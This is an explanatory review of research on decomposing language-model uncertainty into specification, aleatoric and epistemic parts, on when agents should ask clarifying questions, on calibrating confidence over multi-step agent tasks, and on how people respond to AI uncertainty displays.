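*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who won the race?" to show that a language model can be uncertain because a question is ambiguous, as well as because of chance or missing knowledge. The model might give two names a 50% chance each because the user didn't say which race they meant, because the race has not taken place yet, or because the model lacks information about the winner, and the best response is different in each case.

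| Why the model is unsure | Main kind of uncertainty | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| the user has not said which race | specification | ask the user |
| the race is clear, but the model does not know the winner | epistemic | look it up |
| the race takes place next week | aleatoric | give each runner's chances, or decline to name a winner |

*Specification uncertainty* is uncertainty that would disappear if the user said exactly what they meant. The bets on decks A, B and C involved none, because the player always knew which deck the bet was on. Some of the uncertainty about next week's race is epistemic too, because the model could look up the runners' recent form, but no search will reveal the result.

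Model uncertainty is harder to notice here. If the user asked about a race and meant an election, but the model considers only sports, it may find one obvious race and name the winner without a clarifying question.

### When the system can ask

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic does not suit systems that hold conversations. Unlike a classifier that gets only one photograph, a chatbot can ask for more information, so whether its uncertainty about the race is reducible depends on when the conversation stops. The same was true of the engineers, who could always run one more test.

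Users may leave the task unclear, for instance by pasting in a paragraph without saying whether they want a summary or a correction. They may also leave out context. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. They cite a 2020 finding by Min and colleagues that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were similarly ambiguous. More training would not solve the problem, because even if a model learned every country's release date, the question would still not specify a country.

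The paper therefore calls for research on choosing follow-up questions. This resembles active learning, but the aim is to solve the current problem rather than improve the model, and the information comes from a person who may lose patience or not know the answer. A system that never asks has to cover every possibility in a long reply or make an assumption without telling the user. But some questions aren't worth asking. For example, the Harry Potter film opened in Britain and the United States on the same day, so a chatbot that knows its user is in one of the two doesn't need to ask which.

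Kirchhof and colleagues also want systems to explain their remaining uncertainty in words: which answers are possible, why the system cannot choose between them, and what would let it decide.

They discuss three objections to their position. The first is that the old terms are still useful, and they agree, especially for choosing training examples. The second is that a chatbot could learn when to ask questions by imitating records of past conversations. They accept this for standard exchanges such as customer service, but warn that the chatbot might automatically ask for something the user has already told it. The third is that numbers express uncertainty better than words. They agree where another program reads the output, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold.

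Given these concessions, the paper makes a good case for adding a category but a weaker one for dropping the existing two. Vashurin and colleagues' decomposition keeps both and adds specification uncertainty.

### Separating specification uncertainty from chance

In bits, the decomposition is

H(outcome) = E[H(outcome | intent, model)] + I(outcome; intent | model) + I(outcome; model)

where the *intent* is the complete question that the user had in mind. Suppose a user asks an agent whether the next card will be black. In each of these situations the best forecast is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit.

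| Situation | Residual aleatoric | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| one deck, known to be half black | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| two decks, known to be 25% and 75% black, and the user has not said which | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0 |
| one deck, either 25% or 75% black (deck B) | 0.811 | 0 | 0.189 |

The first term, *residual aleatoric uncertainty*, is the average entropy that remains when both the intent and the correct model are known. Vashurin and colleagues point out that asking a clarifying question or using a better model does not reduce it, so an agent can avoid this part of the risk only by declining to answer.

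The specification term measures how much the entropy should fall when the user explains what they meant. In the second situation, the user can supply the missing 0.189 bits by pointing at a deck. The usual entropy split adds these bits to the residual term, giving 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, which wrongly suggests that none of the uncertainty can be reduced.

The epistemic term is the usual mutual information. It is zero in the second situation because the agent already knows what both decks contain, so looking at cards would not help.

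The general version of the decomposition replaces entropy with the expected loss of a forecast, so it also works with squared error. It assumes that a clarification does not change the list of possible answers. The clarifying question "Black or red?" meets that condition, but learning that a user wants a summary instead of a translation does not, because the possible answers are then different.

Two earlier methods, by Bairu Hou and colleagues and by Walha and colleagues, also generate clarifications and measure how the answers vary between them. They classify that variation as aleatoric uncertainty and the rest as epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that the rest can be pure chance. For the half-black deck, these methods would report 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, which would encourage an engineer to try to improve a model that is already perfect. Labelling the remainder epistemic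 does not measure the model's ignorance, even if a method that uses a single model has no other term to represent it.

The specification term can still overstate how much a question will help. Suppose the agent knows that one deck is 25% black and the other 75%, but not which is which. The three figures are the same as in the second row, so an agent following them would ask which deck the user means. Yet when the user says "the left one", the forecast stays at 50%, because the agent does not know what the left deck contains. To improve the forecast, it would need to both ask which deck the user means and look at what that deck contains. The term measures how much a clarification would help an agent that already has the right model, which a language model often lacks.

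### How well does the separation work?

To estimate the terms, Vashurin and colleagues had a large language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write five possible clarifications of each input. An ensemble of smaller models then answered. The researchers measured how spread out the sampled answers were using *semantic entropy*, which first groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

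One test used 1,000 passages, each with a question, and a copy of each passage with the key information removed. Another used 1,141 ambiguous trivia questions and 830 unambiguous ones. The researchers scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen complete one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

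The table compares specification uncertainty with undivided uncertainty, the total entropy. Each cell gives the score for damaged passages and then for ambiguous questions.

| Measure | Smaller Gemma model | Larger Gemma model | Four different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| specification uncertainty | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.60 |
| undivided, without clarifications | 0.73, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.49 | 0.78, 0.50 |
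| undivided, with clarifications | 0.74, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.53 |

Separating the terms matters on ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6 Luna's help alone does not explain the advantage there, because the method in the last row uses the same clarifications without separating the terms and does little or no better than guessing. On damaged passages, however, the advantage over undivided uncertainty without clarifications almost disappears with the larger Gemma (0.771 against 0.761) and with the four different models (0.787 against 0.780).

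A likely reason is that the model has to guess when the passage lacks the answer, so its total uncertainty rises anyway. When a question is ambiguous, a model can assign high confidence to an answer that fits only one reading. Separating the terms is therefore most useful for ambiguous questions, although a score of 0.60 to 0.67 still means that a third or more of the pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

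The pattern was similar for images. Specification uncertainty distinguished images with 30% hidden from those with 10% hidden, scoring 0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets, while every other measure scored below 0.6. For passages read aloud, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.74 for undivided uncertainty.

Separating the terms did not help detect wrong answers to complete questions. With the smaller Gemma, undivided uncertainty scored 0.77 on the passages and 0.84 on the trivia, compared with 0.73 and 0.81 for the residual aleatoric term and 0.66 and 0.68 for the epistemic term.

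That last result shows that the labels can be misleading. An unambiguous trivia question has a settled answer, so a model's uncertainty about it comes from missing knowledge, yet most of the useful signal appeared in the aleatoric term. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, describes an extreme form of the problem. A deployed language model is usually a single network, so there is no disagreement between models to measure, and the formula counts all of its uncertainty as aleatoric. An ensemble should do better, but in these tests much of the uncertainty from missing knowledge was evidently still counted as aleatoric. An agent that took the figures literally would decline to answer questions that a quick search could settle.

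### Do agents ask when they should?

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether language models act on their own estimates of specification uncertainty when they shop on a simulated website or do chores in a simulated home. At every step, the agent states its confidence in its next action and rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask the user a question instead of acting. The agent can't use confidence alone to decide when to ask, because low confidence may mean only that a clear task is difficult.

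Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks. Shopping requests lost words such as "black" or "leather", and household requests became vague, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and carried on. Five language models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, each attempted 100 tasks of each type with this method. They also used two simpler methods, in which the agent could ask but gave only one confidence figure, and in one of these it could see its earlier figures.

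The F1 score combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about, and is high only if both are high. The first three rows of the table are averages over the five models, and the last is a simple calculation for comparison.

| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| one confidence figure | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| one confidence figure, kept in memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
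| separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| asking about every request | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate rating improved F1 by 73% over the simplest method on household tasks, but an agent that asked every time would have had nearly as high an F1 while classifying only half of the requests correctly. The separate rating classified 68% of household requests correctly, so it did distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones. On shopping tasks it classified 49% correctly, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked about complete shopping requests more often than about incomplete ones.

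Rating the request may also distract the agent from its task. Across all the tests, including three sets of tasks with nothing removed, the success rate averaged 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the separate rating. With about 2,500 runs per method, a gap that small could be chance. GPT-5.1's success rate fell much more on realistic copies of websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents that failed only with the separate rating often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

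Matsnev acknowledges that the ambiguity was artificial. A real customer who asks for a shirt without mentioning the colour may not care about it, so the request can be complete. Newer models may also judge requests better. The experiment shows that a separate rating prompts more useful questions than a single confidence figure, but it doesn't show that the rating is reliable enough to decide when to interrupt a user.

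### From one step to a whole task

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and its user cares mainly about whether the whole task succeeds. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues show that an agent can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge the chance that the whole task succeeds.

In their example, two steps depend on the same coin flip. If both steps succeed only when the coin lands heads, a forecast of 50% for each is calibrated. Multiplying the forecasts gives a 25% chance of completing the task, but the task succeeds half of the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, each forecast is still calibrated, but the task always fails.

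For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between them. Deck B is a milder case than the coin, with a correlation of 0.25 between draws, which is why two black cards in a row have a 31.25% chance and not 25%. An agent can get the right figure by multiplying each step's probability given that all earlier steps succeeded.

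Lin and colleagues measured this effect with Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, in the same kind of simulated home that Matsnev used. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the amount of the task remaining, which the environment's planner could calculate. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all would be correct, but all 20 were correct in 62% of runs. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

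Dependence of this sort makes the multiplied probability too low, so it can't explain why agents so often overestimate their chance of success, but overconfidence at each step can. If an agent assigns a 95% chance of success to each of 20 independent steps, the implied chance of completing the task is 36%. If the true chance is 90% per step, the chance of completing it is only 12%. In chains of four separate questions, Lin and colleagues attributed nearly ten times as much of the error to compounded overconfidence as to dependence.

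The alternative is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a forecast made during a successful run is higher than one made during a failed run. The calibration gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the forecasts and the actual success rate.

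| Model and task | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step count | Gap, stated | Gap, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions that need research | 0.59 | 0.56 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.53 | 0.76 | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.29 | 0.77 | 65.0 | 0.9 |

On the research questions, neither difference was statistically significant. On the household tasks, the step count was clearly better in every respect, and Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than guessing would, because it tended to give higher chances of success to runs that failed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the step count was no better than guessing on the research questions. Its forecasts ranked runs better than that, but their calibration gap was 24.8 points. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to the step count therefore has to be measured for each model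 and task.

The baseline had one advantage because the researchers fitted it to the outcomes of other runs. When they corrected the stated forecasts in a similar way, the calibration gap nearly disappeared. But the correction could not fix a poor ranking. For Llama, it gave almost every run the same forecast, which was calibrated but did not help the user identify which runs would fail.

The step count predicts success on household tasks because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the limit. A useless confidence score can therefore look good if it varies with the length of the run. Matsnev took the geometric mean of the confidence figures from each run, which predicted success with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. Replacing the figures with random numbers gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94, because the geometric mean of the random numbers tends to fall as a run gets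 longer.

In all four comparisons by Lin and colleagues, the agents became more overconfident as the runs went on. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low in the first ten steps of the household tasks and 42 points too high in the last ten. This is probably partly because most of the successful runs have already ended by then, so an agent that never lowers its forecast will become overconfident. An average over all steps hides much of this because the early and late errors cancel out.

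When deciding whether to step in, the user should compare the expected result of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue. An accurate forecast of failure isn't enough for this comparison, because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but only the email is worth stopping beforehand.

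### Wrong beliefs that look well supported

Uncertainty can also reveal an error while a model is still working. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token (a word or part of a word) of these traces, for five small models on school mathematics and logic puzzles. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty from the probabilities of the next token, and epistemic uncertainty from how much a small change in the model's parameters would alter those probabilities. They also measured both for the final answer.

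A simple classifier then used the level and trend of these figures to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its best AUROC on the mathematics problems was 0.81, and it reached 0.80 with only the first 300 tokens, early enough to stop a bad attempt and start again. On the logic puzzles, its AUROC varied from 0.52 to 0.80.

The steps that led to wrong answers tended to be more uncertain, as expected, but epistemic uncertainty about the final answer was lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the wrong answers were closer to the models' training data. Their estimate relies on approximations that they cannot fully verify, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent that searches for information only when its epistemic uncertainty about the answer is high will tend to skip the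 search when it is about to make a mistake.

This resembles deck C, where the agent's epistemic uncertainty fell almost to zero as it settled on a false composition. The list of possible intents can fail in the same way. If all five generated versions of "Who won the race?" concern the same marathon, the answers will name the same winner and specification uncertainty will be zero, even if the user was asking about an election. Vashurin and colleagues note that their estimates are only as good as the model that proposes the intents.

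Agents can also be wrong about their surroundings. Suppose the user has named the race, and a search returns last year's results under this year's heading. Every model in an ensemble reads the same name on the page, so the estimates of specification, epistemic and residual aleatoric uncertainty are all close to zero. Running the search again returns the same page. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with similar training can agree on the same error, so a second agent may not help either. The agent needs a different source, such as the organiser's own records, but its uncertainty estimates don't indicate that it should look for one.

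An agent may discover its error too late to complete the task. In the household runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, both models reported an average of about 85% confidence in what they were doing. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, yet only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents had spent too many of their 50 steps undoing the damage. To prevent such failures, a developer therefore has to require an independent check before any action that would be hard to reverse, rather than wait for the agent to report doubt.

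## Do people respond differently to the three kinds?

When an AI system reports uncertainty, a person usually has to decide what to do about it. In experiments with cards, people pay extra to avoid unknown odds, and a little more than that to avoid an incomplete list of possibilities. People clearly respond to the amount of uncertainty in AI advice, but the evidence on whether the kind matters is mixed. Researchers have hardly tested whether knowing the kind leads to better decisions.

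### What people will pay to avoid each kind

Aydogan and colleagues ran their card experiment with 125 students in a laboratory at Bocconi University, Italy. For each of eight decks, a student made twelve choices between a bet that paid €20 if it won and a sure amount, which ranged from nothing to €20. A student who preferred the bet to €7 but not to €9 valued it at about €8. The students chose the winning colour themselves, so nobody could stack a deck against them, and they could inspect the decks afterwards. They received €5 for coming, plus the outcome of one choice played for real money. Before the session, a volunteer picked the sealed envelopes that determined this choice, and the envelopes stayed closed and in view until the end.

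The bet on deck B differs from the bet on deck A in two ways. Its odds are unknown, and it has two stages, because someone first picks a deck from a pile and then a card from that deck. To separate these effects, the researchers added a two-stage bet with known odds, in which the students knew that half the decks in the pile were 25% black and half were 75% black. The fall in value from this bet to deck B measures aversion to ambiguity alone. The further fall from deck B to deck C measures aversion to possible misspecification. The researchers also ran all three bets with decks that were 0% or 100% black.

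The table shows how much each change lowered the average value of the bet.

| What changes | 0% or 100% black | 25% or 75% black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a second stage, with known odds | €0.10 | €1.40 | €0.74 |
| unknown odds for the two compositions | €1.11 | €0.50 | €0.84 |
| other compositions become possible | €0.50 | €0.37 | €0.53 |

Every bet pays €10 on average if the two colours are equally likely, so the students gave up 8.4% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and a further 5.3% to avoid possible misspecification. The combined figure was 10.5%, less than the sum of the two, and the €0.53 is higher than both figures beside it. This is probably because some students gave usable answers for only some of the decks. The students gave up no measurable amount to avoid plain chance, since the average value of deck A did not differ significantly from €10.

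The aversion to misspecification is the less certain of the two results. For the 25% and 75% decks, the €0.37 difference was significant only at the 10% level. But in a regression on all the decks that controlled for the number of stages, the students valued decks like C significantly less than decks like B (p = 0.016).

The second stage had a surprisingly large effect. With the 25% and 75% decks, it lowered the value by €1.40, although the students had enough information to work out that their chance of winning was 50%. Perhaps they found the two-step calculation difficult. The value fell by €1.81 from deck A to deck B, and most of that fall was not caused by unknown odds.

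Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 risk professionals at a congress of actuaries in Berlin to test whether difficulty explained the other results too. The prize was €200, and one participant in ten received real money. The second stage had no significant effect on their average valuation, but they still gave up 13.1% of the expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together. In an online version, 740 students each saw only one type of two-stage bet, so they could not value deck C lower by comparing it with deck B. They gave up 11.2% to avoid the two together. Poor arithmetic and side-by-side comparison are therefore unlikely to explain the aversion.

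People also varied in how they responded. When the researchers classified the first group of students by their choices, about 20% treated all the bets alike, as they should under expected utility theory. Another 31% responded to the kind of uncertainty but not the number of stages, 8% to the number of stages only, and 41% to both.

The design cannot show that the students saw deck C as a case where every model might be wrong. They might have mentally added all the other compositions to the list, making deck C a larger version of deck B. Aydogan and colleagues admit that the distinction can be unclear but call their deck a good proxy. They suspect that fear of misspecification matters more outside the laboratory, but a card game can't test that. It also can't show whether people notice misspecification unprompted, because the instructions told the students that the list might be incomplete.

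### Advice from a system that is unsure

In principle, the kind of uncertainty in an AI system's advice should affect how much weight a person gives it. Suppose the system gives black a 50% chance. If the deck is A, the player can't make a better forecast. If it is deck B, and the player has seen three black cards that the system has not, the player's own forecast is 73% and a bet on black is worth €14.64 instead of €10. The gap in the system's knowledge may be a reason for the player to prefer their own judgement, but chance is not, because it affects the player's forecast as much as the system's.

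*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make this distinction when they estimate house prices. Eighty US residents each saw 12 houses, described by the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. They estimated the price, saw a price range from an AI system, and could then revise their estimate. The ranges varied in width, from 3% to 90% on either side of the midpoint. Half the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a test on the meaning of their term.

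The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

The AI estimate here is the midpoint of the range. A person who changes an estimate from $300,000 to $360,000 after advice of $400,000 gives that advice a weight of 0.6.

People gave significantly less weight to wider ranges, but the label by itself made practically no difference (−0.003, p = 0.95). When a person's first estimate lay outside the range, the weight fell about one and a half times as steeply with "knowledge uncertainty" as with "data uncertainty", though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues report it as a non-significant trend but present it as a finding in their conclusion.

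In a second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices each. All of them saw a range, and half also saw separate ratings of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without, not a significant difference. Among those who saw the ratings and whose first estimate lay outside the range, raising the aleatoric rating from "very low" to "very high" reduced the weight by 0.27. The same change in the epistemic rating reduced it by 0.24, and the two effects were too close to tell apart. When both ratings were very high, people ignored the advice completely in at least half of cases.

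The ratings may have had one effect, which was to make people more likely to reject advice outright. In an exploratory analysis, people did this more often when they saw a high aleatoric rating than when they saw only the range. The result for high epistemic ratings was similar but just short of statistical significance.

In both experiments, people whose first estimate fell inside the range adjusted it much less towards the midpoint than people whose first estimate fell outside it. A wide range is more likely to contain any given estimate, so a very uncertain system can seem to confirm whatever its user already believed.

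The experiments had only 40 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest effect of the label. The advice was also simulated. In the first experiment, the midpoint of the advice moved further from the true price as the stated uncertainty rose, by the same rule for both labels. The label therefore did not help participants judge how wrong the advice was, and ignoring it did not put them at a disadvantage.

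Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found a difference in *More Than Confidence Scores*. In a two-stage experiment, 240 people predicted health-insurance costs with the help of an AI system. Showing either kind of uncertainty significantly reduced their reliance on the system's predictions, compared with showing the predictions alone, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the gap between the two may be small. An earlier abstract, *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), apparently describes the same experiment and adds that people trusted predictions shown with low uncertainty more than predictions shown alone.

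This is the opposite of the trend in Holstein and colleagues' first experiment. It is also hard to justify, since a person who discounts a prediction because insurance costs vary at random will rely instead on a guess that is subject to the same variation. Together, the two projects show that people rely less on advice when its stated uncertainty is high, but they don't show which kind of uncertainty reduces reliance more.

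Professionals seem to want different help for different kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe drugs, gave clinicians two scenarios, each with a different kind of uncertainty, without naming the kinds. Of the clinicians, 59.8% thought the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, while 22.7% would have approached both the same way.

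| What the system should do | Aleatoric scenario | Epistemic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| summarise the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| decline to recommend anything | 15.3% | 46.9% |

These are stated preferences, and clinicians might act differently with a patient waiting. But the preferences fit the deck example. A summary of two drugs is useful when the choice between them is a toss-up, but a recommendation from a system that lacks the relevant knowledge may only mislead.

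### When the model doesn't fit the case

People do not reliably notice on their own when a case is unlike the data a model was trained on. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for such cases, even though it performed worse on them.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of an explicit warning. They told 130 people that an image classifier could recognise cats and dogs but no other animals. A squirrel is to this classifier what a half-black deck is to an agent that considers only 25% and 75%, because the right answer is not on its list. Participants had 18 seconds to check each set of 15 pictures and correct the mistakes. Every set contained five mistakes, all marked with a yellow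 border for low confidence. One group saw mistakes only on cats and dogs, and the other only on animals such as squirrels.

The group with the unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of the classifier higher (3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.85) and corrected mistakes about half a second faster. But they corrected slightly fewer mistakes (an average of 4.25 out of five, compared with 4.57) and were no more or less willing to rely on the classifier. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have relied on the classifier too much and become complacent, because it correctly marked every mistake on an unfamiliar animal. They add that such a small difference may be spurious. Both groups received the warning, so the experiment compares two kinds of mistake and does not measure the warning's effect.

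A system could also warn its users case by case. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes a score from 0 to 100 for how familiar an input is to the model, scaled so that 95% of familiar inputs score at least 90. The display labels this a "confidence score", which could mislead users because the forecast for a familiar input can still be wrong, as with deck C.

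### Do people decide better when they know the kind?

People can respond differently to two kinds of uncertainty without making better decisions. The students who paid to avoid deck B lost money on average by doing so. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether the final price estimates improved, and Asrzad and colleagues report effects on reliance and trust but not on accuracy. The best available evidence concerns uncertainty in general, and it is mixed.

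In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another result, in which hedging lowered confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. Both results can hold because trusting a system less overall helps when its advice is often wrong but does harm when it is mostly right. A warning reliably improves decisions only if it makes people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

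*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* also describes a situation in which information about confidence didn't improve decisions because users struggled with the same cases as the AI system. Knowing the kind of uncertainty might help here, since it could tell users whether their own knowledge, or a colleague's, is likely to add anything. To test this, someone would have to compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without a label for the kind of uncertainty, while keeping the amount of uncertainty the same.

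Until then, a system that reports uncertainty should make the amount clear, because people do respond to that. It should explain the kind of uncertainty by telling users what they can do about it. A house-price system might say that similar houses sell for between $300,000 and $500,000 and that more sales records would not narrow the range. If it lacks data on similar houses, it could suggest asking a local agent. If it was trained only on houses and the property is a houseboat, it should decline to give a price. Developers have to write that response in advance, because the system's uncertainty figures may not reveal the problem.

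They should also judge the warnings by the decisions people make after seeing them. Asrzad and colleagues found that reporting either kind of uncertainty made people modestly more satisfied with the system, but people could be more satisfied and still reject good advice.
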